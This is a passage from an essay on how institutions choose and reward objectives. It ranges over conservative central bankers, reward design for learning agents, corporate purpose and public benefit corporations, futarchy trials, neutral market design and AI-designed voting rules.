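Their model may help explain why Braganza's simulated competitions ended in partial corruption. A scientist who publishes fewer but more careful papers cannot compensate by lowering a price. Schools paid a fixed amount per pupil are in much the same position, so the reassuring result applies least to many of the public services that raise the greatest ethical concern.

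The result also assumes that suppliers weigh consequences, so it doesn't cover a doctor who refuses on principle, whatever other doctors do. More importantly for the debate about crowding out, Dewatripont and Tirole assume that markets don't change people's underlying values. *The Morality of Markets. A Critique* (2025) argues that markets crowd out moral values even so, because they transmit those values imperfectly and less ethical suppliers displace highly ethical ones. Dewatripont and Tirole call for more empirical work.

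### Value capture

Scores can affect people's values even when no money is involved. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes "value capture", in which someone with rich or still-forming values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, often a number, and the simplified version comes to dominate their thinking. For example, a person might buy a fitness tracker to become healthier and end up caring about the daily step count itself.

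Nguyen's examples include American law school rankings. Before the rankings became popular, applicants had to ask what kind of legal education they wanted, and schools could pursue different missions. Many applicants now assume that the best school is the highest-ranked one that will admit them. Nguyen objects that they are letting an institution make part of the decision about what matters to them, using a score designed for easy comparison rather than to suit any particular person.

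Under value capture, a person may sincerely believe that a higher score is the point of the job, and may work harder than ever. This differs from gaming, because someone who games a score knows that it isn't the goal. It also differs from ordinary crowding out, in which a moral motive weakens but isn't necessarily replaced. An institution might find captured people useful, but they would be poor at noticing when its measure had gone wrong.

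People can also have good reasons to adopt a simple target. A runner who aims for a certain time may enjoy running more because of it, and can drop the target if it stops helping. A law school applicant may follow the rankings only because employers do. To distinguish these cases from value capture, researchers need to know what people would choose if the score brought them no benefit.

A suitable experiment could begin by asking new teachers what they hope to do for their pupils. Researchers would then randomly pick half of the schools to circulate a weekly table of test scores that didn't affect pay or promotion. A year later, every teacher would choose in private between two lesson plans, one slightly better for scores and the other clearly better for the aims that teacher had first described. If teachers who had seen the tables chose the first plan more often, and defended it as better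 teaching, that would be good evidence of value capture. If they chose it only when their head teacher could see, that would be evidence that they were protecting their careers.

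## Should an institution be rewarded for society's whole objective?

Many of the failures described so far came from rewards that left out something people value. But economists who study central banks have shown that rewarding an institution for everything society wants from it can also leave society worse off, even if the objective is exactly right and nobody games it.

### The conservative central bank

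A central bank influences inflation by setting interest rates, and for a while it can also influence how much the economy produces. Suppose society wants to minimise

π² + λ(π − πᵉ − k)²

where π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation that workers expected when they agreed their wages, k is how far society would like output to rise above its normal level, and λ is how much output matters compared with inflation. Surprise inflation makes labour cheaper for firms, which then hire more people, so output rises by π − πᵉ.

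Workers have already agreed their wages by the time the bank acts, so it treats πᵉ as fixed. Its best choice is then

π = λ(πᵉ + k) ÷ (1 + λ)

Let λ be 1 and k be 2 percentage points. If workers expect no inflation, the bank does best by creating 1%. But workers can predict this. If they expect 1%, the bank's best choice is 1.5%, and if they expect 1.5%, it is 1.75%. Expectations settle at 2%, the only rate at which the bank does what workers expect. In general, setting πᵉ equal to π gives

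π = λk

Nobody is surprised, so output doesn't rise. Society's loss is 8, but it would have been 4 with the same output and no inflation. The bank can't solve this by promising zero inflation, because workers know it would gain by breaking the promise.

Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, suggested appointing a "conservative" central banker, who cares less about output than society does. A banker with a λ of 0.25 produces 0.5% inflation. Inflation is lower and output is unchanged, so society's loss, still calculated with a λ of 1, falls from 8 to 4.25.

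However, a conservative banker does less to protect the economy from shocks. Suppose that after workers agree their wages, an event such as a change in oil prices is equally likely to lower output by 3 points or raise it by 3. A bank offsets a share λ ÷ (1 + λ) of any shock, which is half if λ is 1 but a fifth if λ is 0.25.

| Bank's λ | Average inflation | Fall in output after a bad shock | Society's average loss |
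|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1.5 points | 12.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.5% | 2.4 points | 10.4 |
| 0 | 0% | 3 points | 13.0 |

The bank that cares only about inflation does worst. The best λ here is about 0.43, a little under half of society's. This agrees with Rogoff's general result that the ideal banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation. Hughes Hallett and Proske, in *Conservative Central Banks*, used Rogoff's model to estimate that a central banker should be almost twice as averse to inflation as society, but less so in countries where output is volatile.

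A different reward can avoid the trade-off, at least in simple models. *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers* (Walsh, 1995) proposed tying the banker's reward to inflation. In this example, the banker would share society's objective but also be penalised 4 for each point of inflation. The penalty per point is the same whatever the shock, so it cancels the constant temptation to inflate without weakening the bank's response to shocks. Average inflation falls to zero, the bank still offsets half of each shock, and society's average loss is 8.5.

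An inflation target can have the same effect, according to *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*. If society wants zero inflation and the bank always overshoots by 2 points, the government can tell it to aim for −2%. But the conservative banker may still be useful. In *Rogoff's 'Conservative' Central Banker Restored*, Herrendorf and Lockwood consider workers who learn something about a shock before they agree their wages. The bank's temptation to inflate then varies from one period to the next, so a fixed penalty or target can't always cancel it.

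### Did independent central banks help?

Many governments have applied a version of this idea by giving central banks a mandate for low inflation and protecting them from politicians. According to *Risks to Central-Bank Independence* (Rogoff, 2021), 45 countries had inflation above 40% in 1992, but by 2019 inflation had fallen in almost every country. Rogoff attributes most of this fall to central-bank independence because of when inflation fell in each country.

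Earlier comparisons between countries were less conclusive. Debelle and Fischer report in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* that industrialised countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation and grew no more slowly. But the relationship with inflation disappeared when researchers added developing countries. Voters who dislike inflation may choose both low inflation and an independent bank, in which case the bank's independence would explain less of the difference in inflation than it seems to.

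Debelle and Fischer also found that countries with more independent banks lost more output in recessions, as Rogoff's model would suggest. In the first half of the 1980s, Germany lost about 3.6% of GDP for each percentage point it cut from inflation, while the United States lost about 1.8%, although Germany's central bank was more independent. This surprised people who thought that a central bank with a tough reputation could reduce inflation with less lost output. The comparison can't show that independence caused the larger losses, because the two countries also differed in how unions and employers bargained over wages.

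### Rewards for a limited learner

Computer scientists reached a similar conclusion by searching for rewards. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separate the reward that an AI system learns from and the objective its designer cares about. For a given learner and range of environments, the best reward is

r* = the r with the highest expected F(h)

where h is everything that happens while the learner pursues r, and F scores that history by the designer's objective. Rogoff's problem has the same form, with the bank as the learner and society's loss in place of F.

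In one of Singh and colleagues' experiments, a simulated animal moves around a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. The objective counts only the time when the animal isn't hungry. Drinking adds nothing to it, but a thirsty animal can't eat. They tried 3,240 rewards, each with a different set of values for being hungry or thirsty. Many did better than any reward based on hunger alone, and all of those penalised thirst. The size of the penalty mattered a lot. The best penalty was 0.04, and some rewards that made water more attractive kept the animal drinking when it should have been eating.

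The animal needed a reward for drinking because it was slow to learn that water would later help it eat. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) tested this explanation with a simulated bird that hunted for worms at the ends of three corridors. A bird that could plan eight steps ahead did best with a reward for worms alone. A bird that could plan only a few steps ahead found more worms when it was also rewarded for trying actions it had not taken recently.

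Better planning would not solve the central bank's problem. Even a perfectly competent bank with society's objective would deliver 2% inflation, because the inflation comes from what workers expect the bank to do. So when an institution fails at a broad objective, it is useful to ask whether more skilled staff would have succeeded. If so, a reward for intermediate steps may help. For example, a health ministry might pay clinics for vaccinations because staff find it hard to see how their work today will affect illness in 20 years. But a ministry that picks the wrong reward may not find out for years, whereas Singh and colleagues could try thousands in a simulation.

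### Profit within the law

The same question arises for companies, which could pursue profit or something closer to society's whole objective. In *A Friedman doctrine*, Friedman (1970) argued for profit because executives work for a company's owners, who generally want to make as much money as possible within the law and "ethical custom". He argued that an executive who spends more on reducing pollution than the law or the company's interests require is spending money that belongs to shareholders, customers or workers. He compared this to an unelected person imposing a tax and deciding how to spend it.

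He also doubted that executives would spend the money well. Someone who is good at running a steel company may have no idea whether holding down steel prices will reduce inflation or just cause shortages.

The economist Michael Jensen later argued that serving several groups at once makes managers hard to hold accountable. Suppose a board tells a manager to serve shareholders, workers and customers, without saying how much each group counts. She can defend closing a factory as good for shareholders or keeping it open as good for workers, and the board has no standard by which to call either decision a mistake. Jensen concluded that companies should maximise their long-run value and treat other groups well as a means to that end. His objection is weaker against a single score that combines several goals with published weights, although somebody still has to choose the weights.

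A company that maximises profit will ignore costs that fall on other people, so the case for profit depends on some other institution making the company pay those costs. The usual proposal is a tax equal to the harm, which Arthur Pigou developed in the 1920s. Suppose two factories each emit 10 tonnes of a pollutant, and each tonne does $30 of damage. The first factory can cut its emissions for $10 a tonne and the second for $50. With a tax of $30 a tonne, the first factory eliminates its emissions at a cost of $100, while the second keeps polluting and pays $300 in tax. Neither manager needs to care about pollution or know the other factory's costs.

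A law that required each factory to halve its emissions would remove the same 10 tonnes but cost $300. However, the tax leaves all the remaining pollution in one place, and the people who live there receive nothing unless the government compensates them. A limit may also be safer if a little more pollution would do far more damage, for example by poisoning a reservoir.

The tax works only if the government can measure the emissions and is willing to charge for them. Factories that report their own figures would have a reason to understate them, much as Chinese cities did with air pollution. A profitable company may also find that lobbying for a lower tax costs less than cleaning up.

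### Shareholders' wider interests

In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, Hart and Zingales (2017) accept Friedman's premise that managers work for shareholders but reject his conclusion that managers should therefore maximise profit. Shareholders are ordinary people, many of whom already pay extra for electric cars or fair-trade coffee. If someone would spend $100 of their own money to prevent $120 of pollution, they might want a company they partly own to do the same.

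Friedman's followers can reply that companies should make the money and let shareholders spend it on good causes. Hart and Zingales agree about charity, because $10 million does as much good whether it comes from the company or from its shareholders. But some damage is much harder to undo than to avoid. In their example, Walmart sells high-capacity gun magazines. Shareholders who worry about mass killings may be unable to prevent as much harm by spending the profits on gun control as Walmart could by not selling the magazines.

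In their model, a company chooses between a clean and a dirty technology. A shareholder votes for the clean one if

clean profit > dirty profit − w × damage

where w, between 0 and 1, is how much the shareholder cares about harm to others. If the clean technology earns $90 million and the dirty one earns $100 million but does $40 million of damage, anyone with a w above 0.25 votes for the clean one. A manager who maximises the share price will nevertheless choose the dirty one. The model assumes that people feel responsible only for decisions they take part in, so they will pay full price for shares in a company that was already dirty. Hart and Zingales therefore want shareholders to vote on such policies.

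They give several reasons for not leaving all this to governments. Politics often works badly, US courts have ruled out some regulation, and it would be hard to write a law that made companies treat their workers with dignity. They also concede that managers might use ethics as an excuse to serve themselves, which is one reason to prefer a vote to leaving the decision to managers.

Voting would bring companies closer to society's objective, but would not fully align them with it. If most shareholders had a w of 0.2, they would choose the dirty technology, even though society as a whole would lose $30 million. People who own no shares would have no vote, however much of the damage they suffered. Hart and Zingales (2022), in *The New Corporate Governance*, report a dramatic rise in shareholders' engagement on environmental and social issues, including some demands that may lower a company's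 market value. This suggests that some investors have wider aims, but it doesn't show how much profit most of them would give up.

### Stakeholder goals

Supporters of stakeholder governance want managers to serve everyone the company affects, including workers, customers, suppliers and local communities. *Restoration A Reply to Professor Rock* (2022) criticises academics for treating a company's value to its stockholders as if it were its value to society.

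One argument for stakeholder goals resembles Rogoff's argument about central banks. Suppose a worker can spend $4,000 of her own time and money learning a company's specialised software. Her knowledge would add $10,000 to the company's output but be useless to any other employer. Once she has learned the software, a manager who cares only about profit has no reason to raise her pay. She can predict this, so she doesn't learn it. If she knew that the manager cared enough about workers to split the $10,000 equally with her, she would learn it, leaving her $1,000 better off and the company $5,000 better off. Shareholders may therefore earn more by hiring a manager who doesn't put them first. This is a reason for managers to treat people who invest in the company fairly, but a much weaker reason to consider people who only live near its factories.

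In August 2019, the chief executives of 181 large companies signed a statement by the Business Roundtable, an American business association, that committed them to deliver value to all stakeholders. This began the best-known test of whether companies would serve stakeholders voluntarily. In *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022) examined more than 600 documents covering the next two years from the 128 US public companies in the group.

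They found little sign of change. Most of the companies' governance guidelines still put shareholders first. Shareholders of 26 companies submitted proposals about carrying out the statement. All 26 companies opposed the proposals, and most said explicitly that signing had not required any changes. The companies continued to tie directors' pay to the share price, and none tied it to a measure of stakeholders' interests. Bebchuk adds that chief executives generally signed without asking their boards for approval, which they would probably have sought for a major change of purpose.

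Dammann and Lawrence (2024), in *CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values*, agree that the statement doesn't reject putting shareholders first, but they think signing it was informative, because executives who didn't mean it risked public embarrassment. Companies that signed were slightly more likely than others to leave Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. They also had higher scores for their treatment of employees, communities and the environment, and their scores for employees and communities improved further in later years.

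The two sets of findings are compatible. Companies that already treated people well may have been more likely to sign, in which case signing would predict good conduct without causing it. Bebchuk and Tallarita's evidence is mostly about rules and pay, so it can't rule out changes in how managers behaved. But it shows that managers' formal rewards stayed the same, which makes it unlikely that they would protect workers at a large cost to shareholders. In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2021), Bebchuk and Tallarita call reliance on corporate leaders inadequate and "substantially counterproductive". It could be counterproductive if, for example, legislators delayed a law because companies had promised to solve the problem themselves.

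### Public benefit corporations

A public benefit corporation writes a wider objective into its charter, which goes further than a pledge. Maryland passed the first law for such companies in 2010, and Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, followed in 2013.

Delaware's law requires directors to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and a specific public benefit named in its charter. The law doesn't set how much each should count. Courts will accept a decision by informed and disinterested directors unless no person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve it. Only stockholders, not workers, customers or the general public, can sue over the balance, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. The company must report to its stockholders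 at least every two years on how it has promoted the benefit.

Two of the leading AI developers use this form. One is Anthropic, whose stated public benefit is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. In 2023 it announced a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and would gain the power to elect a majority of its directors. According to the announcement, a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

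OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation in October 2025. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people, benefits all of humanity. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Under commitments to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, directors must consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions, and a foundation committee can stop a model's release. The attorneys general oversee charities, so they can intervene if the foundation neglects its mission.

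Jensen's objection applies to the general duty to balance, because directors can defend a wide range of decisions by giving more weight to one interest or another. The law makes it safer for directors to give up profit for the public benefit, but rarely requires them to. OpenAI's rule for safety decisions is more precise, because it bars directors from considering stockholders' returns. To avoid the rule, a director would have to argue that a decision isn't about safety.

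At both companies, much therefore depends on who chooses the directors and whether those people will replace directors who neglect the mission. Employees and investors still gain when the shares rise, so their everyday reward can conflict with the charter's objective.

### Tools for designing a reward

An institution's designers have several ways to limit the damage from an imperfect reward. Suppose a regulator pays a water company a bonus for repairing leaks quickly, but worries that the company will neglect water quality.

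The simplest response is to make the bonus smaller. In the example of the teacher who divides her time, a small bonus did little harm and a large one did a lot. A fixed budget would work well if the engineers take pride in clean water, and could avoid crowding out that pride, but it would work badly if the company had no other reason to repair its pipes. Weak incentives aren't always better. Walsh's penalty on inflation can be strong without doing harm because the banker already cares about output.

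The regulator could instead reward both repairs and water quality. This directly addresses the neglect, but the regulator must then decide how to combine the two measures. A company with 90 out of 100 for repairs and 40 for quality has a higher average than one with 60 for each. If the bonus depends on the lower score, as Texas's school ratings did, the second company does better. Using the lower score makes sense when success on one measure can't make up for failure on the other. But the first company could then let its repairs score fall to 40 without losing any money.

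For bacteria in drinking water, the regulator would probably prefer a hard limit, because quick repairs could never justify making people ill. A limit needs no weights, but it gives the company no reason to do better than the limit. It can also become harmful when circumstances change. Milton Friedman wanted the US constitution to fix the growth of the money supply. Rogoff argues that this would have been a mistake, because later changes in how people pay for things made demand for money very unstable.

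One solution is to allow exceptions but attach a penalty to them. Debelle and Fischer describe a model by Susanne Lohmann in which a government can overrule a conservative central bank but incurs a penalty for doing so. The government never needs to, because the threat alone makes the bank respond more strongly to large shocks. Rogoff thinks central banks made the recession after the 2008 financial crisis longer and deeper by being slow to depart from their usual rules. A water regulator could similarly let the company exceed a limit on taking water from a river during a severe drought, provided the company explained the decision publicly and paid a charge.

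Audits deal with false figures. Cheating doesn't pay if

chance of an audit × chance that the audit detects cheating × fine > gain from cheating

If a false repair record is worth £100,000 to the company, the fine is £2 million and an audit detects 60% of false records, the regulator needs to audit a little over 8% of records to make falsification unprofitable. If the largest fine it can impose is £200,000, it needs to audit more than 83%. Large fines let the regulator employ fewer inspectors, but they also make wrongful accusations more serious. Audits of records would not have helped the English eye patients whose hospital met its target honestly while delaying their follow-up appointments. To find such harm, auditors need to look at things the target leaves out.

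The last option is to give the company a narrow mandate and make other bodies responsible for the rest. One regulator might set prices, another might test the water, and the welfare system might help people who can't afford their bills. Others can then judge each body by its own goal. Central banks often work this way. Debelle and Fischer distinguish a bank's freedom to choose its goals from its freedom to choose how to meet them. New Zealand's central bank had only the second, because a contract with the government specified its goals.

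Rogoff warns that the public now expects central banks to take on many other tasks, including reducing inequality, which are sometimes far beyond their powers. A bank that tries to do everything may lose the support it needs to control inflation. But a narrow mandate can also have bad results if other institutions don't do their part. In Debelle and Fischer's model, a central bank that commits itself to low inflation can do harm when the government spends irresponsibly, because the government will then pay for its spending with damaging taxes.

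Friedman's proposal for companies is a narrow mandate of this kind, in which the company pursues profit and the government controls pollution. Another weakness of the proposal is that a company concerned only with profit has good reason to interfere with the bodies that restrain it. The water company might lobby for a smaller inspection budget or offer well-paid jobs to lenient inspectors. Dividing the objective among several bodies is therefore safer when the company cannot influence the others' budgets, appointments or careers.

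## Who should choose the objective?

According to the capture argument, whoever writes an institution's objective tends to write it in their own interests, often without meaning to. For example, a water company that can help write its regulator's objective may not need lenient inspections, because the objective itself could favour the company.

North Carolina's dental board was supposed to protect patients, and most of its members were practising dentists. When other businesses began to sell cheap teeth whitening, the board told them to stop, although the dentists who complained had mostly mentioned low prices and seldom harm. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that the board was not immune from competition law. Its members may have sincerely believed that only dentists could whiten teeth safely, but they also had a financial reason to believe it.

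A 2026 series of essays that includes *Agency* applies the argument to whole societies. It claims that every answer to what society should maximise, from the salvation of souls to total happiness, has suited the people who proposed it. This is too sweeping, because a rich person who wants to maximise total well-being is usually arguing for higher taxes on the rich. An objective can also suit the person who proposes it and still be right. But the argument is a reason to look closely at who chooses the objective.

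### Elected politicians and expert agencies

In most democracies, elected politicians set broad goals and expert agencies work out how to reach them. Voters can remove politicians who serve themselves, which gives some protection against capture. However, goals and methods are hard to separate. Congress told the Federal Reserve to pursue stable prices, and in 2012 the bank's policy committee decided that this meant inflation of 2% a year. Unexpected inflation helps borrowers and hurts lenders, so the choice of target isn't purely technical. Congress could have chosen the target, but its members know less than the bank's staff about the effects of different inflation rates.

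The economist Robin Hanson thinks that democracies fail mainly at combining what people know. In *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* (2013), he proposes a system called futarchy, in which voters say what they want and speculators say how to get it. He explains it in a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *Systems of governance built on prediction markets* (2023):

1. The legislature votes on a formula for national welfare. It might start from GDP and add leisure, nature and international respect.
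2. An agency publishes the resulting figure regularly, and the government issues an asset that pays out in proportion to it.
3. For each bill, traders can buy and sell the asset in two markets. Trades in one count only if the bill passes, and trades in the other count only if it fails.
4. The bill becomes law if the price is higher in the first market.

Suppose the asset pays $1 for each point of welfare, and a trader expects 104 points if a bill passes. If the asset costs $102 in the first market, she should buy it. She gains $2 if the bill passes and she is right, and gets her money back if the bill fails. Purchases like hers push the price towards $104, which helps to show what the bill would do, even if the traders care only about profit.

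Hanson would also auction the right to propose bills and pay successful proposers perhaps 5% of the estimated gain. If someone added a self-serving tax to a useful bill, a rival could earn money by proposing to remove the tax.

The formula itself is easier to capture. Hanson accepts that people who want a particular road could get the legislature to add a term for it, and traders would then correctly predict that building the road raises "welfare". He relies on public disapproval to prevent this, and argues that the result would be no worse than today's politics. That may be too optimistic, because a biased formula affects every later bill, not just one, although anyone can read the formula. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) points out that a handful of people could settle the values in such a system even if a wider vote approved them.

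Hanson thinks hypocrisy is a bigger obstacle. Voters may like a mayor who promises to end prostitution, yet not want the police to arrest many people. If the city gave prostitution a large negative weight in its formula, traders would favour harsh laws that reduced it, and voters might then reject the whole system. So people may vote for an objective that they don't want an institution to pursue.

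### Do conditional prices measure effects?

Futarchy's markets estimate how things will go if a bill passes, which can differ from what the bill will cause. Suppose officials have a secret weather forecast and will build flood defences only if it predicts a flood. National welfare will be 100 in an ordinary winter without defences. In a flood it will be 80 without them and 85 with them. Traders who know how the officials decide will price the asset at $85 if the government builds and $100 if it doesn't. These prices make the defences look harmful, although they would raise welfare from 80 to 85 when the government builds them.

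*Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015) made an early version of this objection. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, Dynomight argues that letting the prices determine the decision does not solve the problem. In one example, coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails. People trade contracts that pay $1 for heads. When trading ends, the organisers flip the coin with the higher price and refund everyone who bought contracts on the other.

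Coin A is slightly better, but traders should pay more for B if they expect someone to find out before trading ends whether it always lands heads or always lands tails. Someone who buys B for 80 cents gains 20 cents if it always lands heads. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse, the bet will be cancelled, and the buyer will get a refund. Dynomight also proves that no change to the payouts can make traders always bid what they believe, as long as a low price cancels the bets.

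In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson discusses an experiment in which Bolton Bailey ran these markets and revealed the truth about coin B a day before they closed. Traders had bid B far above A, as Dynomight predicted, but the prices were correct by the time the markets closed. Hanson agrees that prices are misleading when information arrives after traders set them and before the decision. He would therefore announce each decision just before making it, and let people with inside information trade. In the flood example, officials who had seen a forecast of floods would push the two prices to $85 and $80, which would favour building. Another solution is to make some decisions at random and count only the bets on those.

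The disagreement is now mostly about how practical these precautions are. A foundation would lose little by awarding a few grants by lottery, but a government could hardly use a lottery to decide whether to go to war, and ministers who bet on secret intelligence would reveal it. Dynomight wants more markets of this kind, provided that people treat their prices like correlations in any other data.

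### What the trials of futarchy found

Most real trials of futarchy have been in cryptocurrency, where many projects already let holders of a digital token vote on how to spend shared funds. Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* reports that at least a dozen teams have used markets run by MetaDAO, and that MetaDAO makes all its own decisions this way. These projects can use the price of their token as the objective, so they avoid the hard question of how to define national welfare. But they still require trust. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes ways for a proposer to raise the token price conditional on a proposal passing without creating matching value for token holders. Human reviewers can block such proposals, but that gives the reviewers power.

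Optimism, a cryptocurrency network, ran a more informative trial from March to June 2025. It wanted to fund the projects that would attract the most deposits to its group of blockchains. A market and the network's usual Grants Council each chose five projects from the same list of 22 to receive 100,000 tokens. According to Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*, 430 people made 5,898 trades with play money, after the organisers removed 4,122 suspected bots.

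The market and the council each chose five projects and agreed on two. Deposits grew by about $32.5 million more in the market's picks than in the council's, mostly because of one project that the council had ranked sixth, one point behind fifth. The market picked the two best performers and the worst. Its forecasts were much too high, predicting a total increase of about $239 million across its five projects when the actual increase was about $31 million. The use of play money may partly explain this, since nobody lost anything by exaggerating.

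The comparison is also weak evidence that the market chose better. A council member complained that the council had received only a list of names, with no plans for using the grants, and suggested that a random selection would have made a better comparison. More importantly, the organisers asked forecasters how much each project would grow with a grant but not how much it would grow without one, which favours projects that are growing anyway. When Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* accounted for each project's earlier growth, the apparent effect of the market's grants was no longer statistically significant.

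### Designers who stay neutral

Another approach leaves the choice of objective to policymakers and limits what experts say about it. The economist Shengwu Li proposes this for market design, the work of writing rules for things like auctions, school places and kidney exchanges. Li (2017), in *Ethics and Market Design*, calls it "informed neutrality" between reasonable ethical positions. It splits the overall verdict on a design into

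v(g(d, f(d)))

where d is the design, f(d) is everything that follows from it, g picks out the ethically relevant features, such as welfare, fairness, privacy and individual agency, and v weighs those features against each other. Designers work out f and g, and leave v to policymakers, the people affected and ethicists.

Suppose two buyers bid at auction for an item the seller has no use for. Each buyer is equally likely to value it at any amount from $0 to $100. A minimum price of $50 changes the average results as follows.

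| | No minimum price | Minimum of $50 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's income | $33.30 | $41.70 |
| Buyers' total gain | $33.30 | $16.70 |
| Total gain | $66.70 | $58.30 |
| Chance that the item goes unsold | 0% | 25% |

A designer who believed only in maximising total gain would recommend no minimum. A neutral designer would show the policymaker the whole table, because the seller might, for example, deserve more for having worked hard to make the item. Li applies the same method to fairness, which can mean several things. A rule that makes a strong bidder offer $110 to beat a weak bidder's $100 treats the two differently, but makes their expected gains more equal. The policymaker may not notice that equal treatment and equal expected gains are two kinds of fairness until someone defines them.

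Li argues that economists have no special skill at settling ethical disputes and needn't wait for philosophers to settle them. Experts can still correct ethical views that depend on factual mistakes. For example, someone may object to a market in kidneys because they expect only poor people to sell, and may change their mind if they learn that better-off people would sell too. Some ethical demands also conflict. No school admissions system can always ensure both that no pupils would want to swap places with each other and that no pupil loses a place they wanted to someone with lower priority at that school.

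This neutrality is limited because someone still has to decide which ethical positions are reasonable, and any feature that no designer defines will be missing from the table. Li recognises that designers who don't state their criteria fall back on familiar ones, such as revenue. His method makes it harder for experts to slip their own values into a recommendation, but it doesn't protect against a policymaker who serves private interests.

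### Rules learned from votes

Policymakers could also let the people who live under a rule judge it. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained an AI system to design rules that people would vote for. Participants played a ten-round game in groups of four. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three received equal amounts of between 2 and 10 coins each. Players could keep their coins or put them into a shared fund, which grew by 60% before a rule divided it among them.

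Suppose the richer player contributes 5 of their 10 coins, and the others each contribute their 2 coins. The fund then contains 17.6 coins. Three standard rules would divide it like this.

| Rule | Basis for sharing the fund | Richer player receives | Each other player receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | Coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | Fraction of own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

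Each rule has a drawback. With equal shares, a player gets back only 0.4 of each coin they put in, so contributions fell over time. The libertarian rule encourages people to contribute but preserves the initial inequality. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, richer players contributed less when the others had less to start with.

Koster and colleagues recorded people playing the game and trained neural networks to imitate how they played and voted. The AI system then searched for the rule that won the most votes from these simulated players. To test it, 2,508 new participants played under the AI's rule and one standard rule, then voted on which to use in a final game. The AI's rule won 66.2% of votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8% against the libertarian rule and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian rule. In the most unequal games, it won only 47.4% against the liberal egalitarian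 rule, and neither rule was reliably preferred.

The winning rule mostly paid people according to what fraction of their coins they contributed, but returned almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep mechanism design* that the rule also beat those that human participants devised.

To test whether the system needed human data, Koster and colleagues trained another version on simulated players who maximised their own winnings. When starting amounts were unequal, its rule paid out mainly to the three poorer players. The richer player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off, and 57.2% of 736 participants preferred the original rule. A majority therefore did not simply vote to take from the minority. But the richer player had some protection because the others needed those 10 coins, and a minority with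 nothing to withhold would not have had it.

In *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022) object to calling this method democratic. They argue that democracy also needs leaders who can make strategic decisions, organisations that represent different groups, and debate in which people may change their minds. A system that adds up votes on finished rules leaves most of this out. They also worry about power passing to the companies that own the data and computers.

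Tacchetti and colleagues accept that voting alone is only a limited form of democracy. They add that participants who know they are supplying training data could act strategically to influence the rule. They also say that practitioners don't consider such systems ready for real policy.

The researchers also chose the game, the participants and majority voting, and participants didn't vote on any of these choices. A later method, HCMD-zero, removes the need for researchers to supply rival rules for training. It starts from a random rule and improves it through about seven rounds of votes, but somebody still has to decide who votes.

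### Agreeing on rules instead of goals

Friedrich Hayek and James Buchanan both thought that a society should agree on rules and leave the goals to its members. Hayek favoured general rules that help people pursue aims the lawmaker has never heard of, because no lawmaker can know enough to plan for everyone. Buchanan emphasised consent. Card players can agree on fair rules before the deal because nobody knows who will get the good cards, and he thought citizens could agree on a constitution if they couldn't predict how its rules would affect them personally.

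In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), Buchanan and Gordon Tullock used this idea to choose voting rules. They asked what size of majority would minimise

harm from decisions that others impose + cost of reaching agreement

Requiring a larger majority reduces the first cost and raises the second. Neighbours might let a simple majority choose the colour of a shared fence but require near-unanimity to sell a shared garden.

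People already know a good deal about their own circumstances. Landowners can predict how a land tax would affect them, so a rule that requires everyone's consent lets them block it. Requiring unanimity therefore protects whoever is doing well under the existing rules, even if those rules are unfair.

### Agency as the objective

*Agency* and its companion essays present a recent version of the procedural view. They recommend designing a procedure for society instead of fixing a goal, but accept that designers still need some way to score procedures. That score would be what machine learning researchers call a surrogate loss, a number that training reduces in place of the real target. For example, the makers of a spam filter want few mistakes, but a count of mistakes gives little guidance about small improvements, so they reduce a smoother number instead. For a society, what matters is how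 much people will regret its rules decades from now. Nobody can observe that today, so designers need a substitute. The substitute raises the same questions as any proxy, including how much it differs from the goal and what happens when someone optimises it hard.

The author reasons that people might turn out to want very different things, so a design should settle as little as possible in advance and should therefore aim at people's capacity to achieve whatever goals they have. The argument depends on the link between wide uncertainty and settling little, but the author calls this link a conjecture, drafted with heavy help from a language model and not yet verified.

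The score that *Agency* proposes is

K = the sum, over every possible combination of goals, of p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p is one person's chance of achieving their goal when everyone is doing the best they can for themselves, given what the others do. The multiplication resembles Nash's bargaining formula.

Suppose two commuters each want to reach either the hospital or the airport, which makes four combinations. We score a set of road rules by multiplying the two commuters' chances of arriving in each combination, then adding the four results. If the rules treat them equally, each has a 90% chance when they want different places and 50% when they want the same one, so the score is 0.81 + 0.81 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 2.12. If the rules always give the first commuter priority, that commuter has a 95% chance every time, while the second has 95% when they want different places and 10% when they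 want the same one. The score falls to about 2.00. If we added the two chances instead of multiplying them, the priority rules would score higher, with 5.9 against 5.6.

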